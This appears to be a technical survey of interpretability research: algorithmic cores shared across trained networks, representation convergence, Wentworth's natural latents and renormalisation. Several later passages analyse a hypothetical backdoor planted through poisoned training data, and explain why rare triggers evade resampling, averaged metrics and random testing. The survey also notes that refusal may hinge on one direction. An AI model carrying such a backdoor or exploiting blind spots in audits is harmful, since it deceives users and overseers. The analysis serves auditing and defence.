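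$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = RAR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices have different entries and different eigenvectors. $A$ shrinks vectors along the horizontal axis to 0.9 of their length and vectors along the vertical axis to 0.5. $A'$ does the same along the two diagonals. Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, because a change of coordinates doesn't change eigenvalues. If one network applied $A$ to its first two units and another applied $A'$ to its third and fourth, the subspaces would be perpendicular, but the eigenvalues would still match.

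The Markov chain's transition matrix $T$ has the eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and $0.75 \pm 0.25i$. The complex pair describes a rotation of about 18° per step, with lengths shrinking to 0.79 of their previous value. Apart from the 1, which every transition matrix has, the eigenvalues of the three cores closely matched those of $T$. All three cores had $0.75 \pm 0.25i$, and their third eigenvalues were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

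This looks like strong evidence that the networks learned the same algorithm, but the task forces much of the agreement. Let $x_t$ be a vector that marks the current symbol, with its average subtracted, so that it varies in three dimensions. The average next vector is $T^\top x_t$. If a core records the current symbol as $z_t = Bx_t$, for any invertible $B$, the best-fitting matrix is

$$A = B\,T^\top B^{-1},$$

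which has the eigenvalues of $T$ apart from the 1. Any network that records the current symbol in this way will give the same result, whatever it does with that record. The network doesn't apply $A$ to get from one position to the next, because the next symbol arrives as input.

The agreement is meaningful because random subspaces failed to reproduce the eigenvalues. It shows that each core cleanly records the current symbol. But the rotation and shrinkage describe the sequences, and we would need other evidence to conclude that they describe a computation inside the network.

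### A core that forms at grokking and then expands

Schiffman next trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, using half of the 2,809 possible pairs. All three grokked at around epoch 800, and a compact core appeared at the same time. Before then, the extracted subspace was neither necessary nor sufficient. Tang and colleagues saw loops emerge at the same kind of transition.

To find out what the core does, Schiffman averaged its activations for each answer $c$ and fitted a matrix that maps each average to the one for $c+1$. The matrix's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle before grokking and moved onto it at grokking, which means that the matrix then rotated the activations without shrinking them. The fitting method didn't assume rotation.

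Here too, the task determines part of the result. Adding 1 fifty-three times returns to the starting answer, so a matrix that fits perfectly must have eigenvalues of magnitude 1. But the task doesn't guarantee that one linear map will move 53 answers correctly in a core of about 15 dimensions. Schiffman also tested the map on answers left out of the fit, a better check than the eigenvalues.

The three networks used different sets of rotation frequencies, so their eigenvalues didn't match, unlike in the Markov chain case. Their cores still share a type of operation, but "invariant" has a looser meaning here.

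The cores also grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions when training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. In the growing cores, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed to reduce performance to chance rose sharply, because the networks had added redundant copies.

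Weight decay can enlarge a core because it penalises the sum of squared weights. Splitting a signal across several rotations therefore reduces the penalty, as long as the rotations use separate weights. If the correct answer needs a total signal of 1, one rotation of strength 1 has a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, while four rotations of strength 0.25 have a total penalty of $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$.

Schiffman reports that the enlarged cores approached the maximum of 26 rotations. That count is weak evidence of structure, because 53 averages that sum to zero can span up to 52 dimensions. When they span all 52, a linear map from each average to the next exists and has all 26 rotations, however the averages are arranged. The removal experiments are better evidence of redundancy. They also imply that two runs can have cores of very different sizes just because one trained for longer.

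### One axis for grammatical number

For language models, Schiffman used prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", where the verb should agree with "key" and not with the nearer noun. The score was the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In each of six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the core was a single axis in a late layer. Besides keeping or removing it, Schiffman flipped it:

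$$\tilde h = h - 2\,[(h-\mu)\cdot q]\,q,$$

where $q$ is the axis and $\mu$ the average activation. This reflects the activation to the other side of the average and leaves everything else alone. The table gives the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

| Model | Full model | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
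|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Flipping the axis after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This is strong causal evidence that the axis controls the choice of verb.

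Removing the axis brought performance well below chance, though, so the rest of the activation must favour the wrong verb. The likely reason is the nearer noun, which always had the opposite number in these prompts. That would also explain why the axis alone does better than the full model. The model's usual errors come partly from information outside the core, so a description of the core leaves them out.

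Schiffman also flipped the axis while the models wrote freely. The procedure made each flip strong enough to reverse the preference among the four chosen verbs, so it partly guaranteed wrong forms of "to be". Errors with other verbs, such as Llama's "artificial intelligence have", are more informative because they suggest that the axis represents grammatical number in general.

Prompts' positions along the axis correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 across model families. Any two axes that separate singular from plural prompts will correlate, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number. The single dimension is less surprising in GPT-2 large because the axis there comes from the final state, where the score is a linear function of the activation and the method could only return one direction.

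### A task that needs two cores

The mechanism for IOI, the standard test task in circuit discovery, was harder to locate. A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token was sufficient, and flipping it reversed the answer in all six models. But removing it left the score between 0.80 and 1.00, so the information must also have reached the output another way.

Schiffman then extracted one core at the repeated name and another at the last token, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Schiffman chose the sizes so that removing both cores would lower the score to 0.55 or less. On new sentences and names, removing them lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.61 in the GPT-2 models, but only to between 0.65 and 0.69 in the three larger models, which could still do part of the task without the cores.

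The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from a linear map that predicts the second core's state from the first core's state. Schiffman replaced the first core's state with the one from a prompt with the opposite answer. A model's own map explained 77% of the resulting change in the second core on average, and a map carried over from another model explained 60%. With shuffled alignment between the models, the figure was about zero. This shows that the models carry similar information between the two positions, but they could still use quite different attention heads to do it.

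### Whether whole representations converge

A core concerns one task, but Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations of the same things grow more alike, even between image models and text models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two faults in the usual measurements of similarity between models' representations. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

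To correct for both, the team shuffled which image went with which caption, repeated the whole search over layers, and took the score $c$ that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 therefore becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Linear CKA, a common global measure, compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. A local measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry or even on the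 distances between neighbours. Some global trend remains after calibration, although they regard it as little evidence of convergence.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures in this comparison differ in more than scale. The local measure depends only on which inputs are related, while the global one also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper proposes a global measure that ignores distances. In $H_0$ persistent homology, separate pieces merge at certain links, and the measure is the share of these links that two models have in common. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with model size.

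This measure may not be very global. The link from an input to its nearest neighbour is always one of the merging links, and each link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs. With 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore join nearest neighbours. This may be why the new measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the local one. Comparing only the links that join large clusters would be a better test of global structure.

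When You and colleagues also required distances to agree, the trend with model size weakened at both scales. At their middle setting, alignment fell to about 6% of its original value. That setting is so strict that two distances differing by 5% count for less than 1% of a full match, so the drop doesn't show that the distances are unrelated.

These results are compatible with shared cores. Canonical correlations ignore distances too, and a core with one dimension out of 5,120 would hardly affect a measure of the whole layer. Two models could share the core for every task tested and still have low global similarity.

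### What the criterion discards

The Markov and modular-addition networks each learned a single task with a known structure, so they provide little evidence about how much large models share. The language-model results are more relevant, but both tasks have two possible answers and a score chosen in advance. Schiffman acknowledges that extracting a core from a model with many functions requires a specific hypothesis. It isn't clear what score would isolate a core for planning or writing a proof.

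Schiffman also argues that invariance separates what is essential in a mechanism from artefacts of one run. That works for explaining how transformers in general solve a task, but anyone predicting or repairing a particular model has to treat its peculiarities as part of the mechanism. For example, a network that adds modulo 53 with its own set of frequencies depends on those frequencies, even if no other run uses them.

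Keeping only what models share is riskiest for an auditor. Suppose three models train on the same text, except that someone has added examples to one training set that make the model write insecure code after a certain phrase. The other two models lack this mechanism, so a search for what all three share will discard it. The auditor could instead examine the parts without a counterpart, but that would mean examining 96–99% of the neurons. Schiffman's interventions are useful here because they don't require comparing runs. The auditor could remove or flip a core in the audited model to test whether a safeguard depends on a single direction that is easy to disable.

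## Two theories of why surviving structure should matter

Persistence and importance were linked in some of these experiments but not in others. SAE features that failed to reappear across seeds had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, yet structure lasted longest through the layers a model needed least. Two theories give reasons to expect a link. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the information worth describing is whatever a system stores redundantly, in many places. The other theory comes from renormalisation, a method physicists use to average out fine detail and find which quantities still affect large-scale behaviour.

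### Information that survives resampling

Wentworth starts with a set of variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and their joint distribution. In a network, these could be the activations of a layer's units as the input varies. The procedure is:

1. Discard the value of one variable.
2. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Do the same with another variable, and keep going.

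Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling. They use it to draw samples from complicated distributions, and they usually want the process to forget where it started. Wentworth asks what it remembers. If $X^0$ is the set of starting values and $X^\infty$ the set after endless resampling, the redundant information is the mutual information

$$I(X^0; X^\infty),$$

the number of bits that the final values reveal about the starting ones. An abstraction is a summary $F$ of the starting values that keeps all of this information:

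$$P(X^\infty \mid X^0) = P(X^\infty \mid F(X^0)).$$

Wentworth's main example is a spinning gear. We can infer the gear's speed from any small patch of metal, so if we discard one patch's motion and redraw it from the rest, the new patch turns at the same speed. By this definition the speed is an abstraction, unlike the exact vibrations of the patch's atoms, which are lost.

A simpler case shows how much persistence depends on the number of copies. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each of two sensors reports it wrongly 10% of the time. The sensors agree 82% of the time, so their correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If we redraw sensor A's reading given B's, then B's given A's, and so on, each redraw multiplies the correlation with B's original reading by 0.64. After ten redraws that correlation is $0.64^{10}$, or about 0.01, and B matches its original reading 50.6% of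 the time.

Each redraw depends on all the other sensors, so when there are more sensors, a few wrong readings rarely make it wrong. The table shows how long the majority reading lasts if we pick a sensor at random each time.

| Sensors | Average redraws between changes of majority | The same, per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 4 |
| 11 | 1,300 | 120 |
| 21 | 310,000 | 15,000 |

By contrast, the record of which sensors were wrong disappears once all 21 have been resampled. Resampling therefore separates the shared bit from the individual errors, as the definition is meant to do.

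The majority still changes eventually, because endless resampling erases everything when a finite number of sensors sometimes err. With finitely many variables, only information that they determine exactly can last forever, so the definition needs infinitely many variables for most realistic systems. The result also depends on whether the number of variables or the number of resampling rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth considers $n$ measurements of a stick, each with error $\sigma$, and alternately redraws the length and all the measurements. After $T$ rounds, the estimated length has drifted by about $\sigma\sqrt{2T/n}$. With 10,000 measurements, the drift is about $0.1\sigma$ after 50 rounds and $10\sigma$ after 500,000.

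### What the main theorem says

The theorem assumes that each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of the system from the rest, so that any information passing between them has to go through it. Take a sequence of blankets $B_1, B_2, \dots$ that nest inside each other without overlapping, like successive layers of metal around a point in the gear. Wentworth's theorem states that

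$$I(B_1; B_n \mid F(X)) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

Once we know the abstraction, distant parts of the system carry no further information about each other. This is because information can reach arbitrarily distant blankets only if every blanket along the way carries it. Resampling one variable disturbs at most one blanket, and the others still hold the information and restore it. Any information shared between distant parts therefore survives resampling, so $F$ must include it.

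This would be a strong reason to study what persists. A language model has natural blankets, because the token states at each layer separate the earlier layers from the later ones. But the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, and it gives no estimate of how much information remains outside $F$ after the 32 steps of a 32-layer model.

The proof is also incomplete. Wentworth presented it as a sketch with a physicist's level of rigour, and it relied on a claim that resampling preserves the system's local structure. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who formally proved other parts of the theory, report that Wentworth later judged the proof of this claim incorrect. They sketch a different argument that $F$ contains the information shared by distant blankets, but do not formalise it.

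### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the theorem concerns infinite distances, while useful abstractions hold over finite ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and said he had held back from more formal proofs because he didn't yet know how to handle finite approximations properly.

They disagreed more about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always both on the left or both on the right. Their positions are redundant, since we can learn the side from either one. But we can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then we can learn the side only from the centre of mass. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner were sceptical,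 because physicists use the centre of mass all the time.

The objection seems stronger for neural networks, which have no equivalent of physical space inside a layer. If two units always have the same activation, their sum carries all their information and their difference is always zero. Where the next layer applies a weight matrix to these units, we can store the sum and difference instead and adjust the matrix to compensate. This would remove the redundancy from the layer without changing what the network computes. Treating whole tokens or layers as the variables would avoid some of this arbitrariness, but we could not then detect redundancy among the units within one token's state.

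Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message may determine the original exactly and still be useless without the key. Two networks could therefore share an abstraction in Wentworth's sense even if neither a researcher nor a later layer could read it. Wentworth accepted this and said it had become the main focus of his work. He also conceded that he had been too confident when he said it was basically proven that simple summaries exist, since his theorems don't limit the size of $F$.

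### Natural latents

Later work replaces endless resampling with conditions that can hold approximately in a finite system. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a latent is any variable $\Lambda$ that someone adds to a model to explain the observed variables. It is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: the observed variables are independent once we know $\Lambda$.
- Redundancy: each observed variable is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

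Temperature is the standard example. We can determine it from either of two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, observing the motion of molecules in one region gives us no further information about the other.

The central theorem compares a latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation with a latent $\Lambda'$ that satisfies redundancy. With two observed variables,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

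where $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once we know $\Lambda$. The error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the observed variables still share given $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that either observed variable leaves. The intuition is simple. Both variables reveal $\Lambda'$, and everything they share has to pass through $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ must reveal $\Lambda'$ too.

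Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias is the mediator, and the majority result in the first batch is the redundant latent. The second batch predicts that majority with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits.

The sensors show why grouping variables helps. A single sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, which is too much for the theorem to give a useful bound. A batch of 11 sensors leaves about 0.0015 bits. If we treat two such batches as the observed variables, any latent that fully explains the link between them determines the hidden bit to within 0.003 bits.

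This offers an explanation of why some structure recurs in two networks trained from different seeds. If both networks make the same predictions about two parts of their input, and the internal variables of each fully explain how those parts are related, both must contain any natural latent of the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to appear in both networks. But a network can contain a latent in this sense just by copying its input, because either part alone counts as fully explaining how the two are related. They suggest that networks would represent the latent separately because systems with limited capacity tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, which is a reasonable conjecture but not part of the theorem.

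Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each observed variable determines the same quantity and the variables are independent given that quantity. The two noisy sensors have no exact natural latent.

### A refuted proof and its replacement

A second line of work also uses resampling, but resamples the latent itself. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a version of redundancy in which each variable only has to give about as much information about the latent as all of them together, so the latent can be partly random. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that if two variables satisfy this condition, we can redraw the latent using just one of them and the condition will still hold, with an error at most nine times larger.

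Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample with a ratio above ten, and the group then found cases where the ratio grows without limit. The problem lay in how the theorem measured error. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio of two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This gives little weight to an outcome that is rare under $P$, even if it is much more common under $Q$. In the counterexamples, nearly all the probability fell on one outcome, and the problem came from extremely rare ones. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and attributed them to numerical error.

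The replacement proof, in Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), measures each distribution's divergence from the average of the two. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the latent's redundancy errors for the two variables. After we redraw the latent from the first variable alone, its first redundancy error is zero, and the other errors satisfy

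$$\epsilon_2' \le (2\sqrt{\epsilon_1} + \sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{med}}' \le (2\sqrt{\epsilon_1} + \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{med}}})^2.$$

If all the original errors are 0.01, the new ones are at most 0.09. This finite result covers one redraw of the latent, not the long process in Wentworth's original definition. The earlier failure doesn't affect the theorem about mediators, which has a separate proof.

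No one has proved, for the original measure of error, that an approximate latent of the partly random kind can always be replaced by one that each variable nearly determines. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched numerically for cases where the replacement is much worse. The largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82. They consider this moderately strong evidence that the conjecture is true, but their searches used variables with only two or three possible values. A layer's activations have far more, so the result is weak evidence about whether clean latents exist there.

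### Averaging out fine detail

Renormalisation is a method for finding which details of a system still matter when we look at it more coarsely. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that it could give interpretability a limit it now lacks on how much the discarded details can affect a model's behaviour.

A renormalisation step combines coarse-graining, which merges or removes fine details, with rescaling, which adjusts the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one. For example, we can take a large set of independent random numbers from one distribution, add them in groups of four, and divide each sum by 2 to keep the spread the same. The table shows what happens to three properties of the distribution when we repeat this.

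| Property | Effect of each step | Start | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | doubles | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Variance | no change | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | halves | 1 | 0.03 |

Physicists call a property relevant if it grows under coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same. Here the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal, and the skewness is irrelevant. After five steps, each number summarises 1,024 of the originals, and we can predict its distribution well from the mean and variance alone. Many different starting distributions therefore end up looking almost the same, which physicists call universality.

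"Irrelevant" is a technical term here. Whether a property is irrelevant depends on the scale and on what we want to predict, so a property that is irrelevant to the average may still determine what happens to one of the original numbers.

### Separation of scales

The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want is separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary without materially changing a chosen large-scale behaviour. If $z$ stands for the features we keep, $r$ for those we discard and $O$ for the behaviour, the strong form of the guarantee is

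$$|O(z, r) - O(z, r')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all permitted } r \text{ and } r'.$$

An auditor with such a bound could study $z$ and ignore $r$, even if someone had deliberately hidden something in $r$. This guarantee is much stronger than showing that $r$ has little effect on average. Greenspan and colleagues regard the strict bound as the ideal but think a probabilistic version is more achievable.

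To get a bound, a researcher has to choose the features, a scale that orders them from fine to coarse, a cut-off, a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error. Physics usually supplies the scale, such as distance or energy. Networks don't come with an obvious one, and Greenspan and colleagues treat finding it as an open problem. They consider several candidates:

- In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the noise level could serve as the scale. Overall composition remains visible at high noise, while texture appears only at low noise.
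- In language models, the scale could be the length of text over which something stays constant. Topic and speaker change slowly, and grammar changes from word to word.
- In SAEs, dictionary size could serve as a rough scale, because feature splitting resembles an increase in resolution. They expect the true scale to be more complicated than one setting.

The SAE comparison is loose because separately trained dictionaries don't nest, whereas a coarse-graining step in physics specifies exactly how to compute the coarse description from the fine one.

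Greenspan and colleagues also argue that networks treat some directions as noise, citing gaps in the networks' spectra and the many directions in which activations vary little. But low variance is weak evidence of low influence, as the three-unit example for algorithmic cores showed.

The paper is a research agenda and doesn't claim a bound for any working network. It proposes that future work build a toy model that shows how features combine and become coarser, ideally trained on synthetic data with a known hierarchy. It also proposes developing a general tool, comparable to an SAE, that extracts descriptions of a real model at several scales. Greenspan and colleagues expect separation of scales to hold in toy models and under restricted conditions, but acknowledge that it may weaken in realistic ones.

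### Copies and scales

The gas fits both theories. Its temperature is redundant because it can be measured in any region, and it is a large-scale property because it hardly depends on the motion of any one molecule. In a network, a property can be redundant without being large-scale, or the reverse.

Suppose a model stores the language of a text in hundreds of units, but we study a task whose answer doesn't depend on the language. Resampling would preserve this information, so it would count as an abstraction under Wentworth's theory even though it has no effect on the answer. The theory depends only on how the variables are distributed, so, like persistent homology, it doesn't show whether the information affects the answer. Renormalisation handles this case better because the researcher must choose a behaviour to preserve. If that behaviour is the model's answer, the language is irrelevant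 however many units store it.

Suppose a single unit controls whether the model refuses a request, and its value cannot be inferred from the other units. Resampling erases that value in one step. A renormalisation scheme built around refusal should keep it, but the researcher has to know in advance that refusal matters. Redundancy does not require the researcher to choose what matters, so it is better suited to finding structure that nobody thought to look for.

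Redundancy also complicates the usual test of importance. With 21 sensors, removing any one hardly affects our estimate of the hidden bit, but removing all 21 destroys it. The same may be true of structure that lasts across many layers, in which case deleting one copy at a time would make the most redundant information look the least important.

### A rare but decisive feature

Safety researchers have particular reason to care about features that rarely activate but greatly change a model's behavior when they do. Suppose the phrase that triggers insecure code in the earlier auditing example occurs in one input in a million. If only one unit records the trigger, the other units carry no information about it, so the first redraw will almost certainly switch that unit off.

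Copies help a feature survive, but a rare feature needs more of them than a common one. Suppose the trigger has a prior probability of one in a million, and five noisy sensors all report it, each with the usual 10% error rate. Each report multiplies the odds of the trigger by nine, but after all five its probability is still only about 6%, so resampling would soon erase it. Positive reports must outnumber negative ones by at least seven to make the trigger more likely than not.

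The finite theorems have a related weakness because they measure error in average bits. A trigger this rare carries about 0.00002 bits per input. Even if both observed variables record it perfectly, omitting it from the latent adds only that much to the mediation error, about 2,700 times less than the 0.058-bit error in the coin example. A researcher could therefore find an excellent approximate latent that contains no information about the trigger.

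Under renormalisation, whether the feature counts as relevant depends on the behaviour we choose. If we choose average loss, and the trigger raises the loss by 10 on the inputs that contain it, the average rises by only 0.00001, so the feature would count as irrelevant. Averaging over the features themselves could also hide it. In the example with groups of four, an original value of 10 adds only about 0.3 to the coarse number after five steps, less than a third of the normal spread.

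If the chosen behaviour is instead the worst output on any permitted input, the strict bound can't hold once the trigger is discarded, so any valid proof would have to keep it. Greenspan and colleagues anticipate this problem, using the physicists' idea of a "dangerously irrelevant" quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a definite effect at large scales. They list this as a way their approach could fail, and say it shows the importance of choosing the right behaviours to monitor.

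That is an advantage over redundancy only if someone can prove the bound. Checking it on random inputs is much weaker than a proof. A random sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one in a million inputs, in which case the model would pass the check.

### Experiments on networks

Wentworth reports fairly simple checks on networks trained on the MNIST digits, which examined how information travels over distance, not resampling or natural latents. In their critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner called it worrying that the project had no major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced it. Wentworth answered that it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing while the details of the theory were unsettled. The numerical tests by Lorell and by Harwood and Gillen used small probability distributions instead of networks.

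A direct test is possible but would take a lot of compute. A researcher could train a second model to predict each group of units in a layer from the rest, use it to resample the groups in turn, and pass the result to the later layers. If redundant information matters, the output should stay nearly the same for many rounds of resampling while the details of the activations change. As a control, the researcher could replace the same number of units with values from unrelated inputs. The results could depend on how the units are grouped, so the researcher should also repeat the test after rotating the activation space.

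For renormalisation, Greenspan and colleagues suggest changing only the directions that a scheme labels irrelevant and checking whether the chosen behaviour stays within the error limit. Two experiments described earlier come close to this test. Keeping only Schiffman's grammatical-number axis changed GPT-2 small's score by 0.08, so the axis would fail as a complete description under any smaller error limit. Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they removed unstable SAE features, but they measured only average effects.
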